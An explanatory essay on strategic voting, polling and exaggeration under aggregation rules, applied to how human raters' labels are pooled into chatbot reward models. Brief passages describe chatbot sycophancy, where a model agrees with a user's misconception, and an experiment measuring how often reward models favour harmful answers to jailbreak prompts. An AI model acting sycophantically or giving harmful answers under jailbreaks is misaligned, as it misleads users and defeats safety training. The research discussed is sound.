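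A strategic voter considers what a tie would imply about the risk. In equilibrium, a tie is likely only if the risk is close to 50%, the level at which informed voters would be evenly divided. Once a voter assumes the risk is near 50%, one more patient's story hardly changes the estimate, so only people with cut-offs very close to 50% act on what they have heard. In this example, their share of the electorate is roughly 1 divided by the cube root of the number of voters, which is 10% of 1,000 voters and 1% of a million. The rest vote the same way whatever they have heard, as partisans do, although strong enough evidence would have changed their minds.

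However, the number of people who respond to evidence still grows, from 100 among 1,000 voters to 10,000 among a million, and they decide the result because the others split almost evenly. If the risk is 60%, radiotherapy's chance of winning rises from about 74% with 1,000 voters to 98% with a million, even though its average share of a million votes is only 50.1%.

*Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1997) proved the general result that, as the electorate grows, the fraction of voters who use their private information shrinks to zero, yet the winner is almost certainly the one who would have won if all that information had been public. A candidate who needs x% of the vote to win gets very close to x%. *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) explains that people vote as if the election were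 close and the decisive voter could go either way.

Strategic voting doesn't always improve the result. In the example, 1,000 sincere voters would choose correctly 98% of the time at a risk of 60%, compared with 74% for strategic voters. But suppose the law requires 60% of the vote to approve the treatment. Informed voters would give it 60% of the vote at a risk of 60%, whereas sincere voters would do so only at a risk of 80%. At any risk between 60% and 80%, sincere voters would reject a treatment that more than 60% of them would want if they knew the facts. Strategic voters adjust to the rule, because a tie at the new threshold implies a risk of 60%, and a large enough electorate of them gets the right result.

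The theorem assumes that the facts vary along a continuous scale, which is why a tie can be so informative, and that voters' signals are independent given the facts. It also assumes that everyone knows how preferences are distributed, and that evidence that makes one person favor an option more never makes another favor it less. The last two assumptions are the most doubtful for a group of raters.

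### When a close vote could mean two things

Suppose voters no longer know how keen the country is on radiotherapy. In a keen electorate, 10% want it whatever the risk, and the others have cut-offs spread evenly from 0 to 90%. In a reluctant electorate, 10% never want it, and the others have cut-offs spread evenly from 10% to 100%. The two electorates are equally likely. An informed majority would want radiotherapy above a risk of 40% in the keen electorate and 60% in the reluctant one.

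A close vote could now mean a low risk in a keen electorate or a high risk in a reluctant one. Because voters can no longer infer the risk from a tie, their own evidence stays useful, and about 34% of them keep voting by it however large the electorate becomes. But the results are worse, because the keen electorate adopts radiotherapy whenever the risk is above 21% and the reluctant one only when it is above 79%. The outcome is wrong about 19% of the time, and adding voters doesn't help. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that, in general, when the distribution of preferences is uncertain, more people vote on their evidence but the election usually fails to match the full-information result.

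Elections can also fail when the same news moves people in opposite directions. Bhattacharya (2013), in *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*, gives a condition that rules out this failure. For any change in belief about the facts, a randomly chosen voter must be more likely to switch towards one particular option than away from it. If this holds, a large election gets the full-information result under any voting rule. Some voters can react the opposite way, as long as they are outnumbered for every possible change in belief.

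Suppose a town is voting on a new road that is equally likely to bring many visitors or few. Each resident has a signal that is right 70% of the time.

- Shopkeepers, 30% of voters, want the road if many visitors are more likely than few.
- People who live beside the route, another 30%, want it only if few are more likely.
- Cautious taxpayers, 25%, want it only if they are at least 90% sure of many visitors.
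- The other 15% want it regardless.

The road would get 70% of the vote if everyone knew that many visitors would come, but it would lose with 45% if everyone knew that few would come.

Now suppose everyone votes sincerely. The taxpayers vote against the road, because one good signal makes them only 70% sure. If many visitors are coming, 70% of the shopkeepers and 30% of the people beside the route vote for it. If few are coming, those percentages swap. The two groups are the same size, so the road gets 45% either way and always loses. Voters would learn nothing about the facts from a tie, so nobody has a reason to change their vote. This is an equilibrium in a town of any size, even though 70% of voters would want the road if they knew that it would bring many visitors.

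The equal groups keep the arithmetic simple, but Bhattacharya's result does not depend on them. The town also has a better equilibrium, in which shopkeepers always vote for the road, people beside the route always vote against it, and some taxpayers vote for it when their signals are good. In a large town, the road then wins when it should, but the voting rule does not lead voters to that equilibrium.

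In *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections* (Bhattacharya, 2021), voters choose between two policies on a left-right line. It matters whether they know which policy is further left, because if they don't, evidence that attracts left-wing voters will repel right-wing ones.

Raters could split like this over a chatbot's tone. Evidence that an answer will make patients more cautious might make one rater like it more and another like it less, but evidence that the answer gives the wrong dose should make every rater like it less.

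### A straw poll

All these voters decide without talking to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) examines what happens when jurors can hold a straw poll first. Each juror casts a secret, non-binding vote, everyone sees the totals, and then the jurors hold the real vote. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because sending a message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and nobody can check whether the message is true.

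If everyone is honest in the poll, the jurors no longer have to guess what a decisive vote would reveal about the others' evidence. Honesty is an equilibrium if all the jurors would choose the same verdict once every signal was public. No juror then has a reason to mislead the others, because honest information would lead them to the verdict that juror wants.

In the earlier example of 12 jurors who must all agree, an honest straw poll would let everyone vote for the verdict that most signals supported. The jury would then convict 3.9% of innocent defendants instead of 20.7%, and do as well as it would under the rule that needs only seven votes.

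A single show of hands can pool jurors' evidence only if that evidence is simple. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, point out that one straw vote is enough when each juror has one of two possible signals, but that jurors' impressions of a trial can be much more subtle. A show of hands gives each person only two options, so it would not reveal whether a urologist was 63% or 90% sure.

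The condition about agreement is harder to meet. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) show why in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, using an example with three jurors. Guilt and innocence are equally likely. Two jurors would convict only if all three signals pointed to guilt, while the third would convict if even one did.

Suppose the lenient juror has a signal of innocence and expects the others to be honest in the straw poll. The lenient juror's report can change the verdict only if both cautious jurors have signals of guilt, since otherwise they will insist on acquittal. If both do, the lenient juror wants a conviction, and can get one by falsely reporting a third signal of guilt. The cautious jurors can work this out, so they should not trust the report. In Coughlan's model, if jurors know that their standards differ in this way, no voting rule, including majority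 rule and unanimity, makes full honesty an equilibrium.

### Hidden leanings can make people more honest

Austen-Smith and Feddersen found that under majority rule, discussion can go worse when people know their colleagues' preferences. Suppose each juror is equally likely to be cautious or lenient, and nobody knows which type the others are. Signals are right 70% of the time. A lenient juror has a signal of innocence and is deciding whether to report it honestly.

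Under majority rule, a lie can now hurt the lenient juror who tells it. The lie helps if both colleagues are cautious and have signals of guilt, because it persuades them to convict, which the lenient juror wants. It hurts if both colleagues are lenient and have signals of innocence, because it persuades them to convict when all three signals point to innocence and even a lenient juror wants an acquittal. In 400 such trials, the lie would help in 21 and hurt in 37, so honesty is better.

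Let q be the probability that a juror is cautious and p the probability that a signal is right. A lenient juror with a signal of innocence will be honest if

((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / ((1 − p)³ + p³).

A cautious juror with a signal of guilt faces the same condition with q and 1 − q swapped. When signals are right 70% of the time, both jurors will be honest if q is between about 43% and 57%. When signals are right 90% of the time, the range widens to between 26% and 74%, because colleagues are more likely to have seen the same signal as the juror tempted to lie. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) reaches a similar condition, that people tell the truth only if every type is optimistic that its own type is in the majority. They can't all be optimistic if everyone knows which type outnumbers the other.

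Under unanimity, the lie carries no such risk. If the liar persuades two lenient colleagues to convict when all three signals point to innocence, the liar can still block the conviction by voting to acquit. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that, even if everyone agrees on which way each piece of evidence points, honest discussion by all can be an equilibrium under unanimity only if it is common knowledge that they would never disagree once they had all the evidence. In that case, honest discussion is also an equilibrium under every other threshold.

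They conclude that when a committee begins by asking members to declare their interests, each member learns which others they would benefit from misleading.

But these results apply to claims that nobody can check. If members can prove what they know, unanimity can become the best rule, because a doubtful member can refuse to agree until the others show their evidence. In the three doctors' case, the oncologist has read a trial and can show it to the other two, but the urologist's memory of former patients is much harder to verify.

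### Does the voting rule still matter?

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allowed any form of discussion, with any number of rounds and messages. They proved that all voting rules except unanimity then have the same set of equilibrium outcomes. On a jury of 12, any equilibrium outcome that is possible when two votes are enough to convict is also possible when 11 are needed. Requiring unanimity, whether to convict or to acquit, adds no outcomes to this set and sometimes removes some.

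Their example has four jurors, each with a signal that is right 75% of the time. Two jurors would convict if guilt were at least 40% likely, and two if it were at least 60% likely. If all four signals were public, the jurors would disagree only when exactly two signals pointed to guilt, which makes guilt 50% likely.

Suppose first that the jurors can't talk and that two votes are enough to convict. In one equilibrium, the two less demanding jurors and one demanding juror follow their signals, while the other demanding juror always votes to acquit. The defendant is convicted if at least two of the first three have signals of guilt. If the rule required three votes, the fourth juror would always have to vote "guilty" for the verdicts to stay the same. But when that juror has a signal of innocence and their vote is decisive, guilt is only 50% likely, so they would vote to acquit.

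Discussion removes the difficulty. All four jurors report their signals, agree to convict if at least two of the first three reported guilt, and then all vote the same way. No juror can change the verdict alone, whether the rule requires two votes or three, so nobody gains by breaking the agreement. The jurors' reasons to be honest in the discussion depend on how their reports affect the agreed verdict, not on the number of votes needed.

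This theorem shows that people who talk first could reach the same verdict under every rule, but a group may still settle on different equilibria under different rules. It also assumes that people are willing to vote for a verdict they disagree with when it will pass anyway. Gerardi and Yariv consider 12 jurors, nine who always want to acquit and three who always want to convict. If everyone votes for what they want, the defendant is convicted under any rule that needs three or fewer votes to convict and acquitted under any other. If jurors never vote for a verdict they disagree with, the equivalence still holds as long as each juror could be persuaded either way and each juror's evidence could matter. The first condition fails if a rater is partisan.

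Austen-Smith and Feddersen assume that people vote for what they want after hearing the evidence, so the voting rule can matter more in their model. In both theories, however, discussion can achieve the least under unanimity.

Laboratory groups seem more honest than either theory requires. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, gave some groups common interests and others conflicting ones, and had them decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the rules produced significantly different outcomes, in line with the theory. Discussion reduced these differences and improved decisions under all the rules. Subjects consistently revealed their private information in their public messages.

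The improvement under unanimity is hard to reconcile with Austen-Smith and Feddersen's argument that people with conflicting interests have a reason to lie under that rule. Perhaps many people dislike lying, or don't notice when it would help them. I would be less confident in the honesty of a specialist who has strong views on a treatment and has rated hundreds of answers about it. Such a rater has more to gain from lying than a laboratory subject does, and more time to notice the opportunity.

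### Raters who confer

A company could let the three doctors discuss the chatbot's answer before they submit their labels. The discussion would be most useful if, before giving a verdict, they had to attach whatever evidence they could, such as the oncologist's trial, and describe any evidence they couldn't attach. Requiring them to agree would be risky when much of the evidence is personal experience. The company might also ask raters to declare their interests to it but not to each other, although a doctor's specialty may reveal the interest anyway.

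Discussion also makes agreement between raters weaker evidence that their label is correct. Suppose the answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and three raters with 70% accurate signals share them honestly. If they all submit the label that most of the signals favour, they will be right 78% of the time. A developer who treats their three matching labels as independent would think they were right 93% of the time. Recording each rater's label before and after the discussion would avoid this mistake and show who had changed their mind. But raters who know that colleagues will see their first label may slant it to influence the discussion.

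Alternatively, two raters could work separately and a third could settle their disagreements. With the same signals, the first two would disagree on 42% of items. The third rater would know that their vote is decisive, without having to imagine a tie. In the earlier example where 40% of wrong answers looked right, 73% of the answers that split two raters were wrong. The company could give the third rater that figure from its records instead of relying on the rater to work it out. However, a partisan third rater would decide every disputed item, so it matters more who has that role.

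The company could instead discard a split verdict and send the item to a new panel. Coughlan studied the equivalent for juries, a mistrial. If a jury must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit, a juror's vote can matter when all the others vote to convict or all vote to acquit. A juror can then no longer infer from having a decisive vote that everyone else saw evidence of guilt, so sincere voting can be an equilibrium.

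The drawback is the number of jurors needed. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999), a survey of this research, objects that mistrials waste evidence, because a single majority vote among all the jurors used in the retrials would make fewer errors. That is clearly true of juries of 12 with 70% accurate signals. If the jurors voted sincerely, they would all agree in only 1.4% of trials, so a verdict would take 72 juries on average. But panels of three equally accurate raters do better than a single majority vote among a similar number of raters. Each panel would agree 37% of the time, so an item would need about eight raters on average, and the final label would be right 93% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote among nine raters.

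A rater on such a panel also has a good reason to report doubts. If the other two approve the answer and the third has an unfavourable signal, the answer is 70% likely to be correct. Approving it would make the decision final, whereas dissenting would send the answer to a new panel, and the eventual decision would be right 93% of the time. This holds only while new panels are cheap and their members have no stake in the result. If the company allowed the same person to sit on each panel, a partisan could keep forcing new ones until one reached the answer they wanted.

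Damiano and colleagues propose a recount whenever a vote is close enough to fall within a set range. In their model, a recount is a small burden on every voter. Even people who want opposite outcomes would like to avoid it, so each has a reason to help the likely winner win clearly by voting for whichever option seems to be ahead, given their private signal. In a large election, this motive can outweigh the wish to change the winner, and sincere voting becomes an equilibrium even though recounts almost never happen. The equivalent for raters would be an extra round of unpaid review after a close vote. But the range has to be set carefully, the prior belief must not be too lopsided, and the proof depends on a large electorate. With three raters, close votes are common, so they would often have to do the extra review.

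## What changes when reports are averaged into a training target?

When votes are counted, a rater can change the result only if the other votes are balanced at the threshold, and she can infer something about the other raters' evidence by assuming that they are. If a developer instead averages the three doctors' labels, each label moves the result a little whatever the other two doctors do, so nobody has a reason to imagine a tie. This removes one motive for voting against one's own evidence, but it also lets a doctor who wants a different result shift it on every item, not only on the close ones.

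### A label that always counts

Suppose eleven raters each independently mark the right answer 70% of the time. If the majority decides, one rater's label changes the result only when the other ten split 5–5, which happens on 10.3% of items. If the developer instead uses the share of favourable labels, one label moves that share by 9.1 percentage points on every item. A label therefore has about the same average effect under both rules. But under majority rule, the whole effect falls on items where the other raters split evenly, and a rater can draw conclusions from that.

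Rausser, Simon and Zhao point out in *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games* (2008) that when reports are averaged, a person's influence doesn't depend on what the others do. People can therefore act on their private signals alone, as Condorcet assumed voters would.

Averaging can make honest labelling the better choice where majority rule did not, as in the example of the three raters who judged fluent answers. Answers looked right 90% of the time when correct and 40% of the time when wrong, and under majority rule a rater with a favourable signal did better to vote "wrong". Suppose instead that the developer treats the share of "correct" labels as the probability that the answer is correct, and the raters want to minimise that estimate's squared error. A rater with a favourable signal believes the answer is 69% likely to be correct. If the other two are honest, marking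 it "correct" brings the expected share to 83%, and marking it "wrong" brings it to 50%. The rater does better to label honestly because 69% is closer to 83% than to 50%.

With five raters the comparison reverses (80% against 60%), because fluent wrong answers inflate the average and this developer doesn't correct for that. So even without ties, raters who all want the right answer may misreport to compensate for a biased rule. A developer who knew the error rates could remove that motive by adjusting the estimate.

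### Three ways to use the same labels

Pivotal reasoning applies again if a majority vote sets each item's label before training, because a rater's label then matters only when the other raters are split. The winning label becomes one example among many in the training data, so raters' labels are combined by a vote on each item and the results are averaged over the data set. If an oncologist labels radiotherapy answers with two colleagues and marks every answer correct, the oncologist decides the label only on the items where the colleagues disagree.

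If only one rater judges each item, there is no tie among raters to consider. A rater with a favourable signal should mark the answer correct, since it is 69% likely to be correct. But the reward model learns from all the items together, so reports are averaged across items instead of within them, and the chatbot's behaviour on radiotherapy depends on everyone who labelled similar questions.

The remaining practice is to feed every label separately into one loss function, the measure of misfit that training reduces. Here nobody votes at any stage, and even a rater who is sure to be in the minority has some influence. This practice comes closest to the theory of averaging, although using one rater per item also comes close when the items are similar.

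### How much bias can honesty survive?

A simple model gives an exact answer. Let θ be the share of men like our patient for whom immediate radiotherapy is right, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Each of n raters has seen one case, which favoured radiotherapy with probability θ, and ticks "for" or "against". The developer trusts the reports. If l of the n are "for", the best estimate of θ is

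(l + 1) / (n + 2).

One report moves the estimate by 1/(n + 2). A rater with bias b wants the estimate to equal θ + b, and their loss is the squared distance between the estimate and θ + b.

Consider a rater with a positive b whose own case went against radiotherapy, and assume that everyone else is honest. If this rater is honest too, the estimate equals the average value of θ given all n cases, so it falls short of what the rater wants by b on average. A false report raises the estimate and changes the gap to b − 1/(n + 2). The remaining uncertainty about θ adds the same amount to the loss in both cases. Honesty is therefore best if

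b² ≤ (b − 1/(n + 2))², which simplifies to b ≤ 1/(2(n + 2)).

A rater who wants less radiotherapy faces the same limit in the other direction, so the condition applies to the size of b.

Only the risk of pushing the estimate too far past the value they want keeps biased raters honest. With eight raters, the limit on bias for honest reporting is 0.05. A rater who wants the estimate to be four percentage points too high will still tell the truth, because a lie would raise it by ten points. With 98 raters, a lie raises the estimate by just one point, and the limit falls to 0.005. Our oncologist, with a bias of 0.15, would be honest as the only rater, when the limit is 0.167, but not with one colleague, when it is 0.125.

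Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2013), in *Strategic information transmission networks*, derive the same limit for two groups of people who want outcomes b apart and report to one another. In their model the person receiving the reports also has a signal, which counts towards n. They describe their general condition as an extension of one that Morgan and Stocken (2008) proved in *Information Aggregation in Polls*. In Morgan and Stocken's model, a policymaker polls people who differ in ideology before choosing a policy. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2008), in *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling*, explain that everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium in that model only if the poll is small and the respondents' ideologies are similar, and that an honest poll has a finite maximum size. Morgan and Stocken's result doesn't require squared losses, but assuming them makes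 it possible to calculate the maximum, which is 48 people for a bias of 0.01.

Their policymaker would discount answers from people with a reason to lie. This doesn't change the condition, because when everyone is honest, the policymaker trusts the answers just as a naive one would.

Galeotti and colleagues also found a case in which a biased sender stays honest. If the same report goes to two equally well-informed decision makers, and the sender's preferred decision is halfway between theirs, a lie that improves one decision for the sender makes the other worse. A rater who would mislead either of two developers separately might therefore label honestly if both received the same label.

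For an AI system, n has to be the number of labels that jointly determine a behaviour, which may be far larger than the number of raters per item. If 1,998 labels determine how a chatbot answers questions about radiotherapy, the limit is 0.025 percentage points, and hardly anyone with an opinion on the subject would be below it. One rater may also have supplied many of those labels. Raising the estimate by five points would require falsifying about 100 of the 1,998, and a rater who had supplied 300, half of them unfavourable, could falsify exactly that many without risk of overshooting.

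If the developer trusts the labels, unbiased raters also have a reason to lie. Suppose two partisan raters always tick "for", and an unbiased colleague has seen a case that favoured radiotherapy. The colleague should expect θ to be about two thirds, so each partisan has a one-in-three chance of hiding an unfavourable case. Together, the partisans add two thirds of a false label on average. If the colleague ticks "for", the total is therefore two thirds of a label too high on average. Ticking "against" makes it one third too low, which is closer to the truth. The colleague would have no reason to do this if the developer discounted the partisans' labels.

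### Honest centrists

Morgan and Stocken find that a poll can still be informative when it is too large for everyone to answer honestly. In their equilibrium, centrists answer truthfully and extremists give whichever answer suits their ideology. The fraction of centrists shrinks towards zero as the poll grows, but according to Bernhardt and colleagues, the number of centrists grows without bound, so the policymaker eventually learns the truth. The fraction of voters who respond to evidence also shrinks in large elections, but there it shrinks because voters reason about what a tie would imply. In a poll, it shrinks because each answer moves the policy too little to push it past what the respondent wants.

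The equilibrium requires enough people with views on each side of the policymaker's. A policymaker whose views are far from everyone else's can't learn the truth, however many people answer. In the model above, if every available rater wanted the estimate to be at least five points higher than the developer did, no more than eight of them could be honest, whether the developer hired ten or ten thousand.

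The policymaker also has to account for strategic answers when interpreting the results. Suppose 20 of 100 raters always tick "for", the other 80 are honest, and the true share is 40%. The expected result is 52 ticks "for". A developer who knew about the 20 could subtract them and divide the remaining 32 by 80 to recover the 40%. Morgan and Stocken construct estimators that allow for strategic answers, and show that ordinary polling statistics give a biased estimate and the wrong margin of error.

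Their remedy, as Rausser and colleagues describe it, is to leave out people whom the pollster can identify as strongly biased. With fewer people in the sample, each answer moves the result further, so people again have to worry that a lie will move it too far. Suppose a company has 100 raters whose biases are known and evenly spread from −0.2 to 0.2. If it uses all of them, the limit on bias for honest answers is just under 0.005, and 98 of them would gain by lying if the others were honest. If it keeps the 14 nearest to zero, none has a bias above 0.026 and the limit is 0.031, so all 14 can be honest. From 10,000 such raters, it could keep 157 and still have them all be honest.

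Screening leaves fewer raters, which makes the estimate less precise. By a formula in Galeotti and colleagues, the typical error is about 10 percentage points with 14 honest raters and 4 points with 100. The company must also know which way people lean. It can see a doctor's specialty, but an oncologist may have no particular wish for more radiotherapy, and a family doctor may have a strong one.

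Morgan and Stocken find that when only two policies are possible, citizens reveal some of what they know in a referendum, even when no equilibrium of a poll reveals anything. A developer with strongly partisan raters might therefore learn more from a majority vote on each item than from an average, even though voting leads raters to reason about when their vote would be pivotal.

### Exaggeration on a scale

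A rater choosing between two labels can lie but can't exaggerate. Rausser and colleagues studied what happens when people report a number, which they can exaggerate, and the decision follows the average. In one of their examples, a museum asks a panel of experts what a Monet is worth before bidding for it. The experts all want the bid to reflect the painting's value, but some think the museum should own more Monets and others would rather it bought lesser-known Impressionists.

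In their basic model, each of n people has an assessment, and the right decision is the average of all the assessments. A person with bias b wants the decision to be higher than that by b. Since one report moves the average by only 1/n of its own change, the best reply is to report one's assessment plus

n × b + the total amount by which one expects the others to under-report.

If the others were honest, one of ten raters who wanted to raise the average by two points on a 100-point scale would add 20 points to their honest score. With 50 raters, that person would need to add 100 points, and so would give every answer the top score.

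The others won't be honest if they have biases of their own. Suppose two doctors each score one half of a chatbot's answer from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the right overall score is the average of the two. One wants the average to come out 4 points too high, and the other wants it 4 points too low. Against an honest colleague, each would shift their score by 8 points. But each expects the other to shift too, and shifts further to cancel it. In equilibrium both shift by 40 points where the scale allows, ten times the change each wants in the average. The first doctor gives 100 to any half worth 60 or more, and the second gives 0 to any half worth 40 or less.

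When neither doctor's report hits an end of the scale, the two shifts cancel and the average is exactly right. Information is lost only when a report hits an end. But without those limits there would be no equilibrium, because each doctor would keep increasing the shift in response to the other. Rausser and colleagues prove that when people's biases all differ, at most one person never hits an end.

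As the group grows, more people give the same extreme score whatever evidence they have seen. In the version of the model with evenly distributed assessments, two people's reports can both depend on their evidence only if their biases are within 100/n points of each other, where n is the number of people in the group. If biases are evenly spread from −20 to 20 points, at most three people's reports depend on their evidence, however large the group is. The final average approaches a constant that depends only on people's biases and the ends of the scale. Bernhardt and colleagues report a similar result from a 2005 model by Adam Meirowitz. Candidates in that model see only the average of voters' stated policy preferences, and every voter who answers claims to be as extreme as possible.

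This result is much worse than Morgan and Stocken's, in which the number of honest centrists keeps growing. One reason is that a scale allows exaggeration. Another is that Morgan and Stocken's policymaker expects extremists to lie, whereas the decision maker in Rausser and colleagues' model averages the numbers as if they were true.

Two boxes can preserve some information even when the developer trusts everyone. In the earlier example, 100 raters have biases from −0.2 to 0.2 and each has seen one case. In one equilibrium, 46 of them are honest, 27 always tick "for" and 27 always tick "against". The 54 who ignore their case pull the average towards one half, and moderately biased raters would rather counter that pull by being honest than push the result their own way. About 64 raters tick "for" if the true share is 80%, and about 36 do if it is 20%. The average is wrong but still rises with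 the true share, so a developer who understood the pattern could recover the right figure. However, a rater who labels hundreds of similar items can choose how many to falsify, which makes the two boxes work like a scale again.

Differences between people cause the tug-of-war. If everyone has the same bias, Rausser and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that nobody could do better even by dictating all the other reports. This result depends on the decision maker using a rule that gives people the outcome they want on average when they report honestly. Ten oncologists who all want 15 points more radiotherapy have no reason to mislead a company that wants to follow oncologists' wishes, but they have good reason to mislead one that wants the facts. Raters who share a bias are therefore safest when they serve as what Coyne calls an authority, and may be dangerous when their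 labels serve as evidence.

A developer could also use the median report, which an extreme score can't shift in the same way. Rausser and colleagues cite Gruner and Kiel, who found that the average does better than the median when biases are small enough and worse otherwise. The average's advantage is that it uses everyone's information.

### From averages to reward models

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between answers rather than from averaged scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied how this training pools labels that depend on hidden context, their term for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater was. They proved that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's chance of winning a comparison, averaged over the other answers. The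 name comes from an old voting rule that gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking. The proof assumes that the company compares every pair of answers equally often, has unlimited data, and can give each answer any score.

Voters can gain by lying under the Borda rule. Suppose ten doctors compare three answers to the prostate patient. Answer A recommends radiotherapy now, B recommends regular blood tests, and C recommends no follow-up, which all ten doctors think is dangerous. Six doctors prefer A to B, and four prefer B to A.

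If all ten raters are honest, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 80%. B averages 70%, and C never wins. Now suppose three of the four raters who prefer B claim that C is better than A. A's average falls to 65%, which puts B first, even though six of the ten raters still say A is better than B. The three raters lied only about how A compares with C, the answer all ten consider worst.

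Both sides can do this. If all four supporters of B put C above A, and all six supporters of A put C above B, A wins with 60%, C comes second with 50%, and B is last with 40%. The reward model then scores C, which tells the patient to skip his follow-up, above B, which recommends blood tests.

With only two answers, a rater would gain nothing by labeling dishonestly, since the Borda count is then just the share of votes. Dishonest labeling can help a rater when one set of scores is fitted to many comparisons, because a label on one pair can then affect the ranking of another.

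Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling labels on a public data set from Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They also collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The experiment shows that when honest raters judge by different standards, the reward model's scores reflect a compromise between them, and the developer sees no sign that they disagreed. Partisans could deliberately exploit the same effect.

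Comparisons limit one kind of exaggeration, because a rater can't say that A is a hundred times better than B, but they also hide real differences in strength of feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admission. Most of its users are well off and find information about grants for poorer students slightly annoying, but for a few it determines whether they can afford to go. Comparisons would teach the chatbot to leave the information out. If users gave numerical ratings and the developer fitted them by least squares, the result would be the average benefit, which is higher when the information is included. This holds only if the ratings are honest, and Rausser and colleagues found that people would exaggerate when their numerical ratings are averaged.

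Even with comparisons, raters can overstate how sure they are. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that people choose between answers with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so a rater with a mild preference for A will sometimes choose B. They also assume that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, and that each rater's share of the labels is the same on every question. Under these assumptions, they prove that pooled training serves each person exactly as well as a chatbot that answered every question by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice.

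Averaging gives raters a reason to overstate their preferences. Suppose ten raters contribute equally, and one of them prefers answer A by a gap of 1, which means choosing it 73% of the time. If that rater acted as if the gap were 2, they would choose A 88% of the time, and the chatbot would give answer A 1.5 percentage points more often. Acting as if the gap were 3 would help the rater even more. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating a little more always helps, so the rater has no best report.

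The result is less alarming than it sounds because exaggerating only requires a rater to stop wavering, never to choose the answer that seems worse. In the extreme case where every rater always chooses the preferred answer, the same paper shows that nobody can gain by lying under these assumptions. Exaggeration removes information about the rater's doubt. That loss may not matter for a question of taste, but when labels serve as evidence, this information can be most of what a rater has to offer.

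The two results about reward models also seem to conflict, since raters gain from false comparisons in one but not in the other. The results differ because the chatbot uses the scores differently. The doctors in the Borda example gained because the chatbot always gave the highest-scoring answer. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the chatbot chooses between two answers with probabilities that follow the labels, so a doctor who falsely put C above A would sometimes see it give C. Real training lies between these cases, and raters could gain more from a false comparison when the penalty for straying from the original chatbot is light.

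### Do real raters fit the assumptions?

Most of these results assume that people know how the company will combine their reports. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Few contractors are likely to have read a description of a Bradley–Terry loss, but some strategies need much less knowledge. To benefit from ranking C above A, the doctors must know that A is B's main rival and that scores carry over from one comparison to another. An oncologist who gives every radiotherapy answer top marks needs to know only that higher marks lead to more radiotherapy. In a large pool, giving top marks is close to the best strategy anyway, because overshooting is no longer a risk.

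The models also treat b as a fixed quantity that the rater knows and the developer can often observe. Real labels may not reflect any settled preference. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, so adding more raters of the same kind would not average it away. A 13-point shift is almost as large as our oncologist's bias, and a developer who saw one could easily mistake careless or undecided raters for partisans.

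Raters can be biased without being strategic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, suggests that raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. A rater who shares a user's misconception would then rate the answer that agrees with the user above the correct one. That label is honest by the definition used here, and screening for raters with a stake in the outcome wouldn't catch it. The paper conjectures that the effect would be strongest when the same person writes the question and labels the answers. A company could test this by having a second person label the same items.

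Finally, the models leave out anything a rater might gain from honesty or lose by lying, and in a large pool even a small gain or loss would matter. In the model with two boxes, a single lie removes nearly all of the loss from a bias of 0.15 when there are five raters, 13% when there are 98, and about 0.1% when there are 9,998. So although the condition for honesty becomes stricter as the pool grows, raters have less to gain from lying. A slight dislike of lying could then keep most of them honest, as it did for voters in Laslier and Weibull's large committees. Dishonest labeling is a greater risk with small panels, or with raters who each supply a large part of the data and so can gain much more by lying repeatedly.

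Whether a company can add to that dislike depends on who its raters are. *Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that research on annotator incentives usually assumes contracted professionals, and that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible for ordinary anonymous users. Someone who picks the better of two replies in a chatbot app therefore fits the assumption of no pay for honesty quite well, but usually gains little from one false click. A contractor who labels radiotherapy answers all year has more influence over the chatbot, but could lose the job for labeling dishonestly.

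## Can the training rule make honest labelling each rater's best choice?

A company that can't tell honest labels from dishonest ones might still find a training rule under which honest labelling is best for each rater, whatever the others report. Game theorists call such a rule strategyproof. Under it, the urologist would not have to guess how many partisans are in the pool or how far they exaggerate. Strategyproof rules exist, but they ignore part of what raters could tell the company, or they charge raters money. They also assume that raters already know what they want, which is often untrue of people whose labels serve as evidence.

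### Trouble starts with three options

Suppose nine raters each name the best of three chatbot answers, and the answer with the most votes wins. Four prefer A and three prefer B. The other two rank C first, B second and A last. If everyone is honest, A wins with four votes. If the two who prefer C name B instead, B wins five to four, a result those two prefer.

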